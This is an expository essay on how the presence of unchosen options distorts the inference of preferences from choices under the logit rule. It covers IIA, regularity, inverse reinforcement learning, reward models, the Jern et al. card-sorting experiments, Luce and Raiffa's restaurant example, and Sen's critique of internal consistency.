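# How irrelevant options bias the inference of preferences from choices

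## Reading preferences off choices, and the assumption that a third option does not matter

Preference inference means estimating what an agent values from its choices. An economist who wants to know how much commuters mind waiting for a bus may look at how they travel. An engineer who wants a robot to carry a cup the way its owner would may record the owner's movements. Neither can observe the preferences directly, so both must infer them from a record of what someone chose and, when it is available, what else that person could have chosen.

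Suppose someone picks A from the set {A, B, C}. An observer will conclude, at least tentatively, that this person prefers A to B. C seems irrelevant to that comparison because the person did not choose it, and the standard statistical methods for inferring preferences assume that it is. When this assumption fails, the presence of C distorts the estimated preference between A and B, even if nobody wants C.

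The *choice set* is the set of options from which an agent chooses, and the observer's idea of it may differ from the agent's. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an option. When the agent acts step by step in an environment, researchers usually speak of *reward* instead, and inferring preferences from such behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) states the inverse problem as extracting the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts the two uses Ng and Russell had in mind: modelling how people and animals learn, and giving an artificial agent a reward function with which it can do well in some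 domain. A reward function is also often a much shorter description than the behaviour itself. For example, "arrive soon and hit nothing" could summarise a long table of a driver's responses to different situations.

A demonstration is also a choice from a set, though less obviously. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats guiding a robot arm along one path as choosing that path over every other path the arm could have followed. It also treats switching a robot off as a choice between pressing the button and leaving the robot alone. Nobody writes such choice sets down, so the observer has to supply them.

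### The logit rule and its inversion

People do not choose the same thing every time, so the observer needs a model that turns utilities into probabilities. The usual one is the logit rule. If u(x) is the utility of option x, the probability of choosing A from the choice set S is

P(A | S) = exp(u(A)) / Σ exp(u(x)), where the sum runs over every x in S.

Each option has a weight, the exponential of its utility, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total weight. Only differences in utility matter, because adding the same number to every utility multiplies every weight by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Roboticists call this rule the Boltzmann model, and psychologists call it the Luce-Shepard rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies it with the multinomial logit model from economics and, for choices between two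 options, with the Bradley-Terry model.

Many versions multiply the utilities by a "rationality parameter", β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that choice is completely random when β is zero, and that the agent always takes the best option in the limit as β goes to infinity. Choices alone reveal only the product of β and utility, so a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can look the same as someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully. The calculations below set β to 1.

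The rule runs from utilities to choices, and Bayes' rule turns it round:

P(u | A, S) ∝ P(A | S, u) × P(u).

Here P(u) is what the observer believed about the agent's utilities beforehand, and the left-hand side is what the observer should believe after seeing the agent choose A from S. Suppose the observer starts with two equally likely hypotheses, the first that A has twice the weight of B and the second that B has twice the weight of A. The agent chooses A from {A, B} with probability 2/3 under the first hypothesis and 1/3 under the second, so seeing this choice once raises the observer's belief in the first from 1/2 to 2/3. Seeing it again raises that belief to 4/5.

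If C is added to the choice set with a weight of 1 under both hypotheses, the same as the weaker of A and B, a single choice of A has probability 2/4 under one hypothesis and 1/4 under the other. The ratio is still two to one, so the observer still arrives at 2/3. C does not affect the inference because the total weight is the same under both hypotheses. With realistic numbers of options and hypotheses, the full calculation is often intractable, as Jeon and colleagues note, and researchers then approximate it or use the single reward function that fits best.

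Shares make the estimate easier to see. Suppose that a large number of choices from {A, B, C} divide 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The ratio of two shares is the ratio of the two weights, so

exp(u(A) − u(B)) = 60/30 = 2, and u(A) − u(B) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The same step puts B ln 3, or about 1.10, above C. If C is removed, the weights of A and B are still two to one, so the rule predicts 67 per cent for A and 33 per cent for B. The 10 per cent of choices that went to C splits between A and B in proportion to their existing shares. The rule fixes this prediction even though the observer has never seen anyone choose between A and B alone. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) gives a parallel case, in which shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent imply a prediction of 89 per cent for the leader against either of the others.

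### Independence of irrelevant alternatives, and regularity

What fixes the prediction is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA: the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on which other options are present. For any two choice sets S and T that both contain A and B,

P(A | S) / P(B | S) = P(A | T) / P(B | T).

The logit rule implies this, because the two probabilities share a denominator, which cancels:

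P(A | S) / P(B | S) = [exp(u(A)) / Σ exp(u(x))] ÷ [exp(u(B)) / Σ exp(u(x))]
= exp(u(A) − u(B)).

Nothing about C remains on the right.

IIA also implies the logit rule, provided that each option has some chance of being chosen over any other. The psychologist Duncan Luce began from what he called the choice axiom: the probability of choosing A from a large set equals the probability that the choice falls within some smaller set containing A, times the probability of choosing A from the smaller set alone. In the example, 0.6 = 0.9 × 2/3. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, show that this axiom is equivalent to IIA and restate Luce's theorem that, under the condition above, the axiom holds exactly when choices follow the logit rule. They also prove that without this condition, the axiom describes an agent who keeps only the options that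 are best by some consistent preference and then applies the logit rule to break the tie.

*Regularity* asks for less. It requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing another:

P(A | S with C added) ≤ P(A | S).

The logit rule satisfies regularity, since adding C increases the denominator of A's choice probability and leaves the numerator unchanged. Researchers commonly regard regularity as the weakest form of rational choice, according to *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026). Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, credit the condition to Block and Marschak (1960) and note that every random utility model satisfies it. In such a model, each choice maximises a utility function that may vary between people or occasions.

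A group's choices can violate IIA but satisfy regularity even when each person chooses consistently. Suppose the shares of 60, 30 and 10 come from a hundred people with fixed rankings, and all ten who chose C rank B second. Without C, the split between A and B is 60 to 40, but the logit rule predicted 67 to 33. The odds of A over B are 2 with C present and 1.5 without it, so IIA fails. Regularity holds because adding C back moves ten people from B to C and nobody to A. The logit prediction is wrong because the observer fitted one set of utilities to people whose tastes differ.

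Anyone with a fixed ranking who picks A from A, B and C would also pick A from just A and B, so adding C cannot make A more popular in a mixture of such people. An agent who draws up a shortlist, however, can violate regularity. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 6, 3 and 1, and adding C removes B from the shortlist. A's probability then rises from 6/9 to 6/7, or from 67 to 86 per cent. Psychologists call any change in the relative choice of two options a *context effect* if the other options cause it. Every context effect violates IIA, and the effect of a decoy, a third option placed to push people towards one of the other two, can also violate regularity.

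### The condition on voting rules that shares the name

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" to the condition that, under a voting rule, the group's ranking of A against B should depend only on how the voters rank those two. In his impossibility theorem, he proved that with three or more candidates, no rule for turning voters' rankings into a group ranking can meet this condition and a few other modest requirements unless one voter dictates the result.

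That condition is a requirement on a procedure for combining many rankings, whereas IIA for choices describes how someone chooses, and may be true or false of a given chooser. For example, say that 25 of 100 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, 40 rank them B, C, A, and 35 rank them C, A, B. Then 60 prefer A to B, 65 prefer B to C, and 75 prefer C to A. Whoever wins, one of the losers could withdraw and leave a two-way race that the winner would lose by majority vote. If A wins and B then drops out, C would beat A 75 to 25, even though no voter's ranking has changed.

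Luce encouraged the confusion by calling his axiom a natural probabilistic formulation of Arrow's principle. Paramesh Ray objected in 1973 that it fell "in a different category altogether". Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues found a formal link, but it leads to a condition that Arrow discussed for choices, under which adding options the agent would not pick does not change the choice. The voting question becomes relevant again when one model learns from many people. If those people differ, fitting a single logit model to their choices also aggregates their preferences, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that this can violate natural axioms for aggregating rankings.

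### From Luce to reward models

Luce published the rule in 1959, and the economist Daniel McFadden gave it a different foundation in 1974. According to *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the economics Nobel that the two men shared, psychologists treated an individual's choice as random in itself. McFadden instead assumed that each person always chooses the option with the highest utility, and that choices appear random only because the analyst lacks information. In his model, a person's utility for an option has a part common to everyone with the same observed attributes, such as age and income, and a private part that the analyst cannot see. If the private parts are independent across options and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the population's choices obey the logit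 rule.

*Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) traces this approach to Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. McFadden later recalled in Access Magazine that the practical aim was to forecast how individual travellers would respond to a rerouted bus line or a new railway, which the cruder models of the time could not do.

IIA entered the model with the assumption that a person's private tastes for different options are independent, and this assumption is its weakest point. Someone with a private liking for buses will like two similar buses, so their tastes for those two options cannot be independent. Gerard Debreu objected to Luce's model in 1960 that the odds should shift when a new option closely resembles an existing one, which is now known as the red-bus problem, and McFadden called IIA a "sometimes undesirable property". Analysts still had good reasons to accept it. The formula is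 easy to compute, and, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, IIA lets an analyst estimate how people weigh two alternatives using data only on those who chose one or the other.

Reward learning adopted the logit rule, including IIA, under the name of the Boltzmann model. Early work, such as Ng and Russell's, assumed optimal behaviour, but *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes how several groups with different motives soon converged on the Boltzmann model instead. If people are assumed always to choose the best option, each choice implies that the chosen path is at least as good as every other, so one mistake can rule out the true reward function. The logit rule avoids this by treating mistakes as unlikely rather than impossible. Jeon and colleagues also justify the rule from information theory, because among all models of an agent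 whose choices come within a given distance of the best reward on average, it assumes the least beyond that. But Luce's axiom concerned distinct options, and *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) observes that a robot's possible paths form a continuum in which each path has many similar ones.

The rule is still widely used. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies it to agents who are still finding out what they value. According to *From Weights to Words* (2026), the predominant way of aligning frontier AI systems is to train large models to predict human choices, and the standard choice model for this is Bradley-Terry. People usually compare answers two at a time, but a third option can still affect the inferred preference between two answers. If A beats C by six to one and B beats C by three to one, the fitted scores imply that A beats B by two to one,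 even though nobody has compared A with B.

### How a third option misleads, and when it informs

C can mislead the observer by changing what the chooser does. Suppose that a person offered only A and B takes each half of the time, but that adding C changes the shares to 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C. An observer who sees only the choices from all three options will estimate a utility difference of ln 2 in A's favour and predict that the person would choose A over B 67% of the time when offered only those two, instead of the actual 50%. The person may really value A more when C is available, but then whether they prefer A to B depends on the menu, and a single utility for each option cannot express that.

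The inference can also go wrong when C does not change how the person values A and B. Suppose the person is indifferent between A and B, and C is a near-duplicate of B that differs in no way they care about. A sensible chooser might take A half of the time and split the other half evenly between B and C, for shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent. The logit rule again puts A's utility above B's by ln 2. The error comes entirely from the model, which treats B and its near-duplicate as two distinct alternatives.

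The observer may also be mistaken about whether the chooser considered C. If someone values A, B and C equally but notices C only three times in five, the choice shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. An observer who assumes that C was always considered will estimate its utility as ln 2 below that of the others. The comparison of A with B is still correct, but only because each option has its own separate utility. Where the reward depends on features that options share, such as price or distance, underestimating C will also lower the estimate for whichever of A and B resembles it. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that an observer who has to guess the choice set may guess wrong and so infer the reward less accurately. The reverse mistake is also possible, when the chooser can see an option but is not allowed to take it.

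An observer who responded to this by ignoring C would discard useful evidence. Sometimes the chooser learns something about A and B from the menu, and a choice that shifts for that reason violates IIA without being irrational. An observer can also learn from a rejected option what the choice was about. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns that the person wants it to avoid the rug, but learns nothing about the goal. If the person instead demonstrates a path around the rug, the alternatives include paths that never reach the goal, so the robot can also learn that reaching the goal matters.

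## What rejected options tell an observer: a study of 47 choices

Alice orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich and a cookie. If hers was the only box with eggplant, an onlooker may conclude that she likes eggplant. If every box had an eggplant sandwich and only hers had a cookie, she probably wanted the cookie. Her lunch is the same in both cases, so the onlooker's conclusion depends on the boxes she rejected. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) uses a similar example to introduce its account of such judgments. In that account, people start from a rough idea of how preferences produce choices and reason backwards from the choice to the preference.

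To test the account, the researchers gave 85 students 47 cards. Each card showed one person's choice among up to five bags, which held combinations of the items X, A, B, C and D. The chosen bag always contained X. For about half of the students, the items were candies, and they sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. For the other students, the items were electric shocks to different parts of the body, and they sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person could tolerate X.

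Two of the candy cards show how much the rejected bag affects what an observer can infer. In choice 47, someone took a bag containing only X and left a bag containing A, B, C and D. This suggests a strong liking for X, since the person gave up four candies for it. In choice 14, someone took a bag containing X, A, B and C and left a bag containing only D. This suggests almost nothing about how much they like X, because nearly anyone would rather have four candies than one.

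### Working back from the choice

The model takes the utility of each bag to be the sum of its items' utilities, and uses the logit rule to turn these sums into choice probabilities. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the observer's beliefs about the utilities u after a choice c, dividing P(c | u) × P(u) by P(c). The divisor is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the choice averaged over all the utilities that the observer thinks possible. A choice is evidence for a set of utilities only if those utilities make it more probable than this average. Choice 14 is close to certain whatever the person likes, so P(c | u) and P(c) are nearly equal and the observer's beliefs barely change.

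A toy example isolates the effect of the number of rejected options. Suppose X is worth either 0 or 2, and everything else is worth 0. A person choosing between X and A takes X with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, if X is worth 2, and with probability 0.5 if it is worth 0. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.76, so an observer who began with even odds should be 64 per cent confident that X is worth 2. If the person instead takes X over A, B, C and D, each in a separate bag, the probabilities are e²/(e² + 4), or 0.65, and 0.2. The ratio rises to about 3.24, and the observer's confidence to 76 per cent. More rejected bags would raise the ratio further, but never above e², or about 7.4.

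Putting the four items in one bag makes no difference if they are worthless, because the bag is then worth no more than A alone. If each item is worth 1, however, choice 47 favours the higher value of X by 6.6 to 1, and choice 14 by only 1.1 to 1.

For the experiment, Jern and colleagues assumed that an observer expects each candy to have a utility of about 4, give or take 2, and starts with a one in five chance that X is the person's favourite. Choice 14 changes neither figure. Choice 47 raises the expected utility of X to 5.73 and the chance that it is the favourite to 90 per cent. Someone whose favourite is X would make choice 47 only about three times in a thousand, but the choice is strong evidence because people with other favourites would make it even less often.

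### Four ways to sort the cards

Bayes' rule gives a probability distribution for each card, but sorting the cards requires a single number for each. Jern and colleagues compared four candidates for that number. The table shows how closely each candidate's order matched the average human order, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Cards sorted by | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
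| Expected utility of X, given the choice | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probability that X has the highest utility, given the choice | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the choice, if X has the highest utility | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| How improbable the choice is overall | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The last two use only part of Bayes' rule, and each goes wrong. Someone whose favourite is X will take it over one alternative 83 per cent of the time, but over four separate alternatives only 55 per cent of the time. Sorting by this probability alone therefore treats extra rejected options as evidence *against* a liking for X. Sorting by improbability alone fails on cards such as choice 7, in which all four bags contain X. Each bag has only a one in four chance of being picked, but the pick gives no evidence about whether the person likes X.

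The students made neither mistake. On average, they ranked the choice of X over one other candy at position 30.5 out of 47. The average position rose to 37.7 with two separate alternatives, 40.6 with three and 42.3 with four. Choice 47 ranked highest, at 44.4.

Their agreement was weaker on shocks, where the logic partly reverses because taking one shock instead of four gives no information about X. Some students sorted by how tolerable X seemed in itself, others sorted by whether it seemed the most tolerable of the five, and a third group fitted neither description well.

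### Conflicting clues and imperfect choosers

Psychologists had previously explained such judgments with separate principles. In 1974, Newtson tested two of them by describing students who chose how to spend a Friday evening: babysitting for a professor, going to the beach or filling in for a friend at the library. One principle is that a choice reveals more about a particular motive when the chosen option has fewer other attractions. The other is that it reveals more when the rejected options have more attractions. Newtson could not say what should happen when the two principles conflict.

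Jern and colleagues repeated the test with candies and 160 online participants. In the conflicting case, Lee chooses a bag containing X and A over two other bags of two candies each, and Rachel chooses a bag containing only X over two bags of one. Lee gave up more, but Rachel's choice has fewer possible explanations. Participants judged that Rachel liked X more, as Newtson's had and as the model predicts. Rachel's choice is stronger evidence because the observer doesn't know how much the other candies are worth to each person, and Lee may have wanted A. If the observer knew that every other candy was worth the same, the two choices would be equally informative, because the extra candy in each of Lee's bags would cancel out. Participants' judgments also matched the direction of the model's predictions in the other seven comparisons, but the experiment was too small to show whether the sizes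 of the differences matched.

A third experiment tested whether observers expect other people always to take what they like best. If so, seeing someone take X over A a second time would add nothing, since the first choice already showed which they prefer. The 30 participants saw eight pairs of choices that would be equally informative if people always took what they liked best. In every pair, participants favoured the choice that is stronger evidence under the logit rule, so they evidently allowed for some slips or hidden motives. They did so even when the extra evidence was a duplicate, as when someone takes X and leaves two identical bags of A.

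### A rival account based on surface features

People might reach the same answers without any model of how others choose, by looking at features of the card such as how many candies the person took, how many bags the person left, and whether X was in all of them. Jern and colleagues listed ten such features and fitted a weight to each. Even with all ten, the features did not fit the average candy ranking as well as the model did, although the model had no parameters fitted to the data. When they fitted the weights on some cards and tested them on others, the correlation was 0.77, against 0.98 for the model.

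The result for shocks is less decisive. A version of the feature account that guards against overfitting reached 0.88, close to the model's 0.90, and a single feature beat the model for 21 of 39 students, though not the same feature for all of them. *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* (2011), which first reported the card-sorting data, dismissed the feature account as "psychologically implausible". In 2017 the same researchers wrote only that their analyses "do not discredit" it, which is a fairer reading of the shock results.

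### Children's use of rejected options

Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, applied essentially the same model to earlier experiments with young children. In one, three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box of toys, and then picked which of three toys Squirrel liked. On average, they picked the type he had taken in 0.96 of two rounds when the box had held nothing else, 1.29 when that type had made up half of the box, and 1.67 when it had made up only 18 per cent. A puppet grabbing at random would draw five red discs about once in 32 tries from the half-and-half box, but only about once in 5,300 from the 18 per cent box.

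The number of rejected toys affected the inference even though those toys were all alike. This is reasonable if the alternative explanation is that Squirrel grabbed toys at random, because each extra blue flower makes a run of red discs less likely by chance. But the number should not matter if Squirrel first decided between discs and flowers and then reached for one.

Even 16-month-olds take some account of which options were available. After watching someone pick a boring toy six times from a set of mostly exciting ones, they offered that person a boring toy 44 per cent of the time. When the boring toy had been the only option, they did so 9 per cent of the time.

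Children can also use a rejected toy to compare two others. A puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over C seven times out of ten. Although the puppet never chose between A and B, and had picked B more often in total, 86 per cent of a group of preschoolers concluded that it preferred A. What an informed person rejects can also change what children want for themselves. In *If you don't want it, neither do I*, four-year-olds avoided an option that an adult had rejected after looking inside the boxes, but chose at random if the adult had not looked.

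### Whether observers notice the menu unprompted

Sorting 47 cards side by side draws attention to the available options in a way that everyday life seldom does. In six experiments with 10,092 American adults, Hu, Moon and VanEpps (2026), in *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others' Preferences*, found that observers consistently gave too little weight to the number of options. In the first experiment, as Chicago Booth describes it, people either chose a side dish from a menu of two or six, or saw someone else choose. Those who chose liked their dish more when it came from the longer menu. Observers largely failed to anticipate this, and according to Misbach (2026), in *Choice Context Matters*, they treated a choice from two options much like a choice from six.

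The neglect shrank when participants considered several menu sizes together, as people did in the card-sorting task. Similarly, in *People use inverse planning to rationally seek social information from objects*, participants had to decide which of two hidden choices would tell them more about a stranger, and they picked the one from the larger or more varied set. People can evidently use rejected options correctly, but often don't think to do so.

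Language models can make similar inferences. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave several models the 47 choices, two cards at a time, in the spring of 2024. When GPT-4o was prompted to reason before answering, its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks.

### Choosers who are swayed by what they reject

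All of these inferences assume that the rejected options did not change the chooser's preferences. Jern and colleagues acknowledge that their model relies on IIA and so has the red-bus problem. They suggest replacing the logit rule with the probit model, which can account for similarity between options. Probit fitted the card rankings about as well, at 0.97 for candies and 0.90 for shocks, so the experiment does not show that human observers assume IIA in particular.

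Probit would not solve the decoy problem, however, because it is still a random utility model and so cannot violate regularity. Suppose that people who prefer A take it from {A, B} two thirds of the time, and people who prefer B take A one third of the time. Someone who prefers A is then twice as likely to choose it as someone who prefers B. If a decoy C raises those figures to 80 and 60 per cent, someone who prefers A is only a third more likely to choose it. The rejected decoy therefore weakens the evidence for a preference for A, whereas every additional rejected option in the toy example strengthened the evidence for a preference for X.

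No published study appears to test whether people make this correction when they judge someone else's tastes. The closest evidence, from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), concerns other kinds of error. People who had to explain an agent's behaviour mentioned false beliefs as well as tastes, and gave less weight to inconsistency over time. Observers therefore do not attribute every choice to taste. But someone swayed by a decoy need not be mistaken about any of the options, so an observer who looks only for false beliefs would miss the decoy's influence.

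## The diner and the frogs' legs: a menu that informs the chooser

An extra option can change a choice by giving the chooser information about the other options. Duncan Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave the standard example in 1957. A man in a strange city walks into a modest restaurant, where the waiter offers him broiled salmon for $2.50 or steak for $4. In a first-rate restaurant he would order steak, but he doesn't trust this one and asks for salmon. The waiter returns from the kitchen, apologises, and says that the chef also has snails and frogs' legs at $4.50 each. The man detests both but changes his order to steak.

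The diner's tastes have not changed. Experience has taught him that only good restaurants serve snails and frogs' legs, and he trusts a good restaurant to cook a steak well. Luce and Raiffa also describe a doctor who diagnoses tuberculosis, hears from the nurse that "undecided" is an allowed answer, and then decides that the patient does not have tuberculosis. This switch is unjustified because the doctor learns nothing about the patient's lungs from the extra answer.

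### What the diner learns, and what an observer would conclude

Suppose that 30 per cent of such restaurants are good, and that 80 per cent of good ones and 10 per cent of poor ones serve frogs' legs. By Bayes' rule,

P(good | frogs' legs) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77.

The waiter's first list was also evidence, since most good restaurants would have included frogs' legs. If the diner thought that list was complete, he should have put the chance of a good kitchen at 0.06/0.69, or about 0.09.

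Suppose steak is worth 4 to the diner if the kitchen is good and 0 if it is poor, while salmon is worth 2 either way. The expected utility of steak is 0.35 on the short menu and 3.10 on the long one. If he applies the logit rule to expected utilities, and almost never orders snails or frogs' legs, he orders steak 16 per cent of the time from the short menu and 75 per cent from the long one. The extra dishes make him more likely to order steak, which violates regularity as well as IIA, even though he has reasoned correctly.

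An observer who ignores the diner's beliefs will get his tastes wrong. If the observer sees him only in restaurants with the long menu, the diner orders steak three times as often as salmon, so the observer infers that steak's utility is ln 3 higher. The observer will then predict that he orders steak 75 per cent of the time in a restaurant with the short menu, when he actually does so 16 per cent of the time. If the observer sees him equally often in both kinds of restaurant, 46 per cent of his orders are steak, and he seems almost indifferent. But if the diner knew the quality of the kitchen, he would order steak 88 per cent of the time in a good restaurant and 12 per cent in a poor one.

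A better model assigns utilities to good steak, bad steak and salmon, and lets the diner's beliefs about the kitchen depend on the menu. The observer then has to estimate both beliefs and tastes, and one evening's choice cannot separate them. For example, a diner who is 77 per cent sure the steak will be good and values good steak at 4 expects about as much from steak as one who is certain and values it at 3.1. Watching a regular customer who already knows the kitchen would help separate the two. It would also test the explanation, because frogs' legs on the menu should not affect that customer's choice.

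### The last apple and the offer of coffee

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) uses cases like this to argue that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a party guest takes a pear from a tray that holds several pears and one apple, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. He prefers apples but thinks it rude to take the last one. An observer who saw him choose only from one-apple trays would conclude that he prefers pears. Similarly, someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake may want the largest but not want to look greedy.

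Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell another of Sen's examples. A man invites a woman he met a few hours ago to have coffee, and she accepts. He then mentions that they could also smoke marijuana together, and she decides to go home. She learned something about him from the second offer, just as the diner learned something about the kitchen from the frogs' legs.

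Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the apple case is different. We can say what a good steak or good company is without mentioning the menu, which only provides information about them. But an apple is "the last one" only in relation to the rest of the tray. More information would change the diner's choice, but not that of the guest, who already knows all he needs to know about the apple.

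### Buyers who learn from the range on sale

Shoppers can also learn from a menu about what they themselves want. In the *compromise effect*, an option tends to gain share when the addition of a more extreme one makes it the middle option. Wernerfelt (1995), in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*, shows how fully rational consumers could produce this effect if they know roughly how their tastes compare with other people's and infer from the products on sale which one suits them.

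For example, suppose a shopper wants a slightly cheaper coffee machine than the average buyer but doesn't know what the average buyer spends. She takes the middle of the price range and aims 10 per cent below it. If the shop has machines at $100 and $200, she aims for $135 and buys the $100 one. If it also has one at $300, she aims for $180 and buys the $200 one. Her tastes are the same in both cases, but an observer who assumed that each machine had a fixed utility would find her choices contradictory.

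Her rule works only if the range reflects what buyers want, and a seller who knows she uses it could add an expensive machine to mislead her. *Contextual Inference in Markets* (Kamenica, 2008) therefore models both buyers and firms. If firms know something relevant that buyers do not, the compromise effect can arise in equilibrium. Buyers learn rationally from the product line, and firms design it with this in mind. Firms may then offer premium loss leaders, expensive products that increase demand for the others.

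Kamenica gives the same kind of explanation for choice overload, in which people buy less when they have more to choose from. A shop that stocks only two jams has probably picked popular ones, so an undecided buyer can take either with some confidence. The buyer can't infer that a given jam is popular when the shop stocks thirty.

These models show that the compromise effect need not be a mistake, but they don't show how often real buyers reason this way. In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, researchers measured where participants thought the available products lay on a scale of price and quality, then used the answers to predict how large a context effect inference alone would produce. For the products tested, inference accounted for two thirds of the average effect. The rest needs another explanation, such as noise in comparing options, which can also affect a rational chooser.

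A forecaster may not care which explanation is right. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* proposes "as-if" models meant to predict context effects whatever their mechanism. A shop could use such a model to predict how many $200 machines it will sell if it adds the $300 one, but the prediction would not show whether a shopper who switched had learned something or had merely been swayed.

### Saving the assumption by redescribing the options

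A defender of IIA can answer all of these examples by describing the options more fully. "Steak" becomes "steak with a 9 per cent chance of being good" on the short menu and "steak with a 77 per cent chance of being good" on the long one. These are different options, so a diner who rejects the first and takes the second has not contradicted himself. Luce and Raiffa similarly advised analysts to reformulate the problem until the available options no longer affect what the chooser believes.

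Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn this reply into a general method. For each option, the analyst decides which changes to the menu are relevant to choosing it. Taking an apple from a tray of two might count as the same option as taking one from a tray of three, but not as taking the only apple. They prove that redescribing options this way can remove inconsistencies and never creates new ones.

An analyst who treats every menu as relevantly different can remove any inconsistency. Four dishes can form 11 menus of two or more, and redescribing each dish by the menu it appears on produces 28 options, each on only one menu. Choices from different menus can then never conflict, because the menus have no options in common. IIA therefore holds whatever the diner chooses, but choices from ten of the menus can't be used to predict the choice from the eleventh.

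The analyst therefore has to stop redescribing the options at some point, and cannot tell from the choices where to stop. Someone who knows the etiquette will treat the last apple on a tray as a different option from one apple among several, and will ignore the colour of the tray, but that knowledge comes from outside the choices. Bhattacharyya and colleagues rightly conclude that redescription leaves Sen's argument intact. When choices conflict, either the chooser is incoherent or the analyst has left out something the chooser cares about, and the analyst cannot tell which from the choices alone.

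Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, ask how many rankings an analyst needs so that every choice is the best available option according to at least one of them. The diner needs two, one for menus with frogs' legs and one for menus without. No pattern of choices among N options needs more than N − 1 rankings, but as N grows, almost every pattern needs that many. We therefore learn something substantial about a chooser when two rankings are enough to explain their choices among many options.

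An analyst who counts rankings can still miss a simple explanation. If there are 16 slices of cake and someone always takes the second-largest of those on offer, the analyst needs four rankings to account for the choices, even though a wish not to look greedy explains them all.

### Ranking only where the choices agree

Another approach is to keep the ordinary descriptions and accept that some options will remain unranked. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, count A as better than B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. Based on the diner's original two orders, steak and salmon both rank above snails and frogs' legs, but they remain unranked against each other because he chose each when he could have had the other. This is more cautious than the observer's earlier conclusion that he was almost indifferent, since indifference would mean that he was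 happy with either dish in either restaurant.

The criterion cannot rank options in a circle. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. The person must choose something from {A, B, C}, but any choice would pass over the option ranked above it, which the criterion does not allow.

But it can leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose someone chooses A from {A, B}, B from {B, C}, C from {A, C}, and A from all three. A then ranks above B, and B above C, but A and C are unranked because the person has chosen each over the other. An observer therefore cannot use B to compare A with C, although the logit rule would allow this.

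Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion never ranks anything else on the menu above what the person chose. They also prove that no other criterion with this property can rank a pair that theirs leaves unranked.

They reject unlimited redescription because choices would then reveal little about welfare. They suggest testing whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A car's colour would, so it belongs in the car's description. A bad steak is equally bad if a friend orders it, so quality belongs in the steak's description. The rudeness of taking the last apple fails the test, because the guest would not be rude if the host handed it to him. The analysis therefore leaves apples and pears unranked, even though he prefers apples. The analyst may exclude his choices from one-apple trays, but only for a reason from outside the choices.

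The criterion also fits poorly with the logit rule, under which every option has some chance of being chosen. If the observer counts every slip as a choice, then with a long enough record they won't be able to rank any options. To use the criterion on noisy choices, the observer would have to decide how rarely someone must choose B over A for it to count as never.

### A person as a bargain between subagents

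*Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, a short online post, suggests that a person might be a negotiation between "subagents" with different preferences. In its example, someone prefers a dinner party to a walk with a friend, but chooses the walk when staying home alone is also an option. The person's introverted side likes staying home best and the party least, and the extroverted side has the opposite ranking.

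According to the post, some bargaining rules violate IIA, including the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which is meant to give each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When no option does this exactly, a natural version of the rule picks the option where the smaller of the two fractions is largest. Suppose the two sides value the options as follows, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

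| Option | Introvert | Extrovert |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner party | 4 | 10 |
| Walk with a friend | 6 | 6 |
| Home alone | 10 | 0 |

If staying home is not possible, the most the introvert can get is 6. The party gives the introvert 67 per cent of that maximum and the extrovert 100 per cent of theirs, while the walk gives the extrovert only 60 per cent, so they settle on the party. If staying home is possible, the introvert's maximum rises to 10. The party now gives the introvert only 40 per cent of that maximum, so they settle on the walk, which gives each of them 60 per cent.

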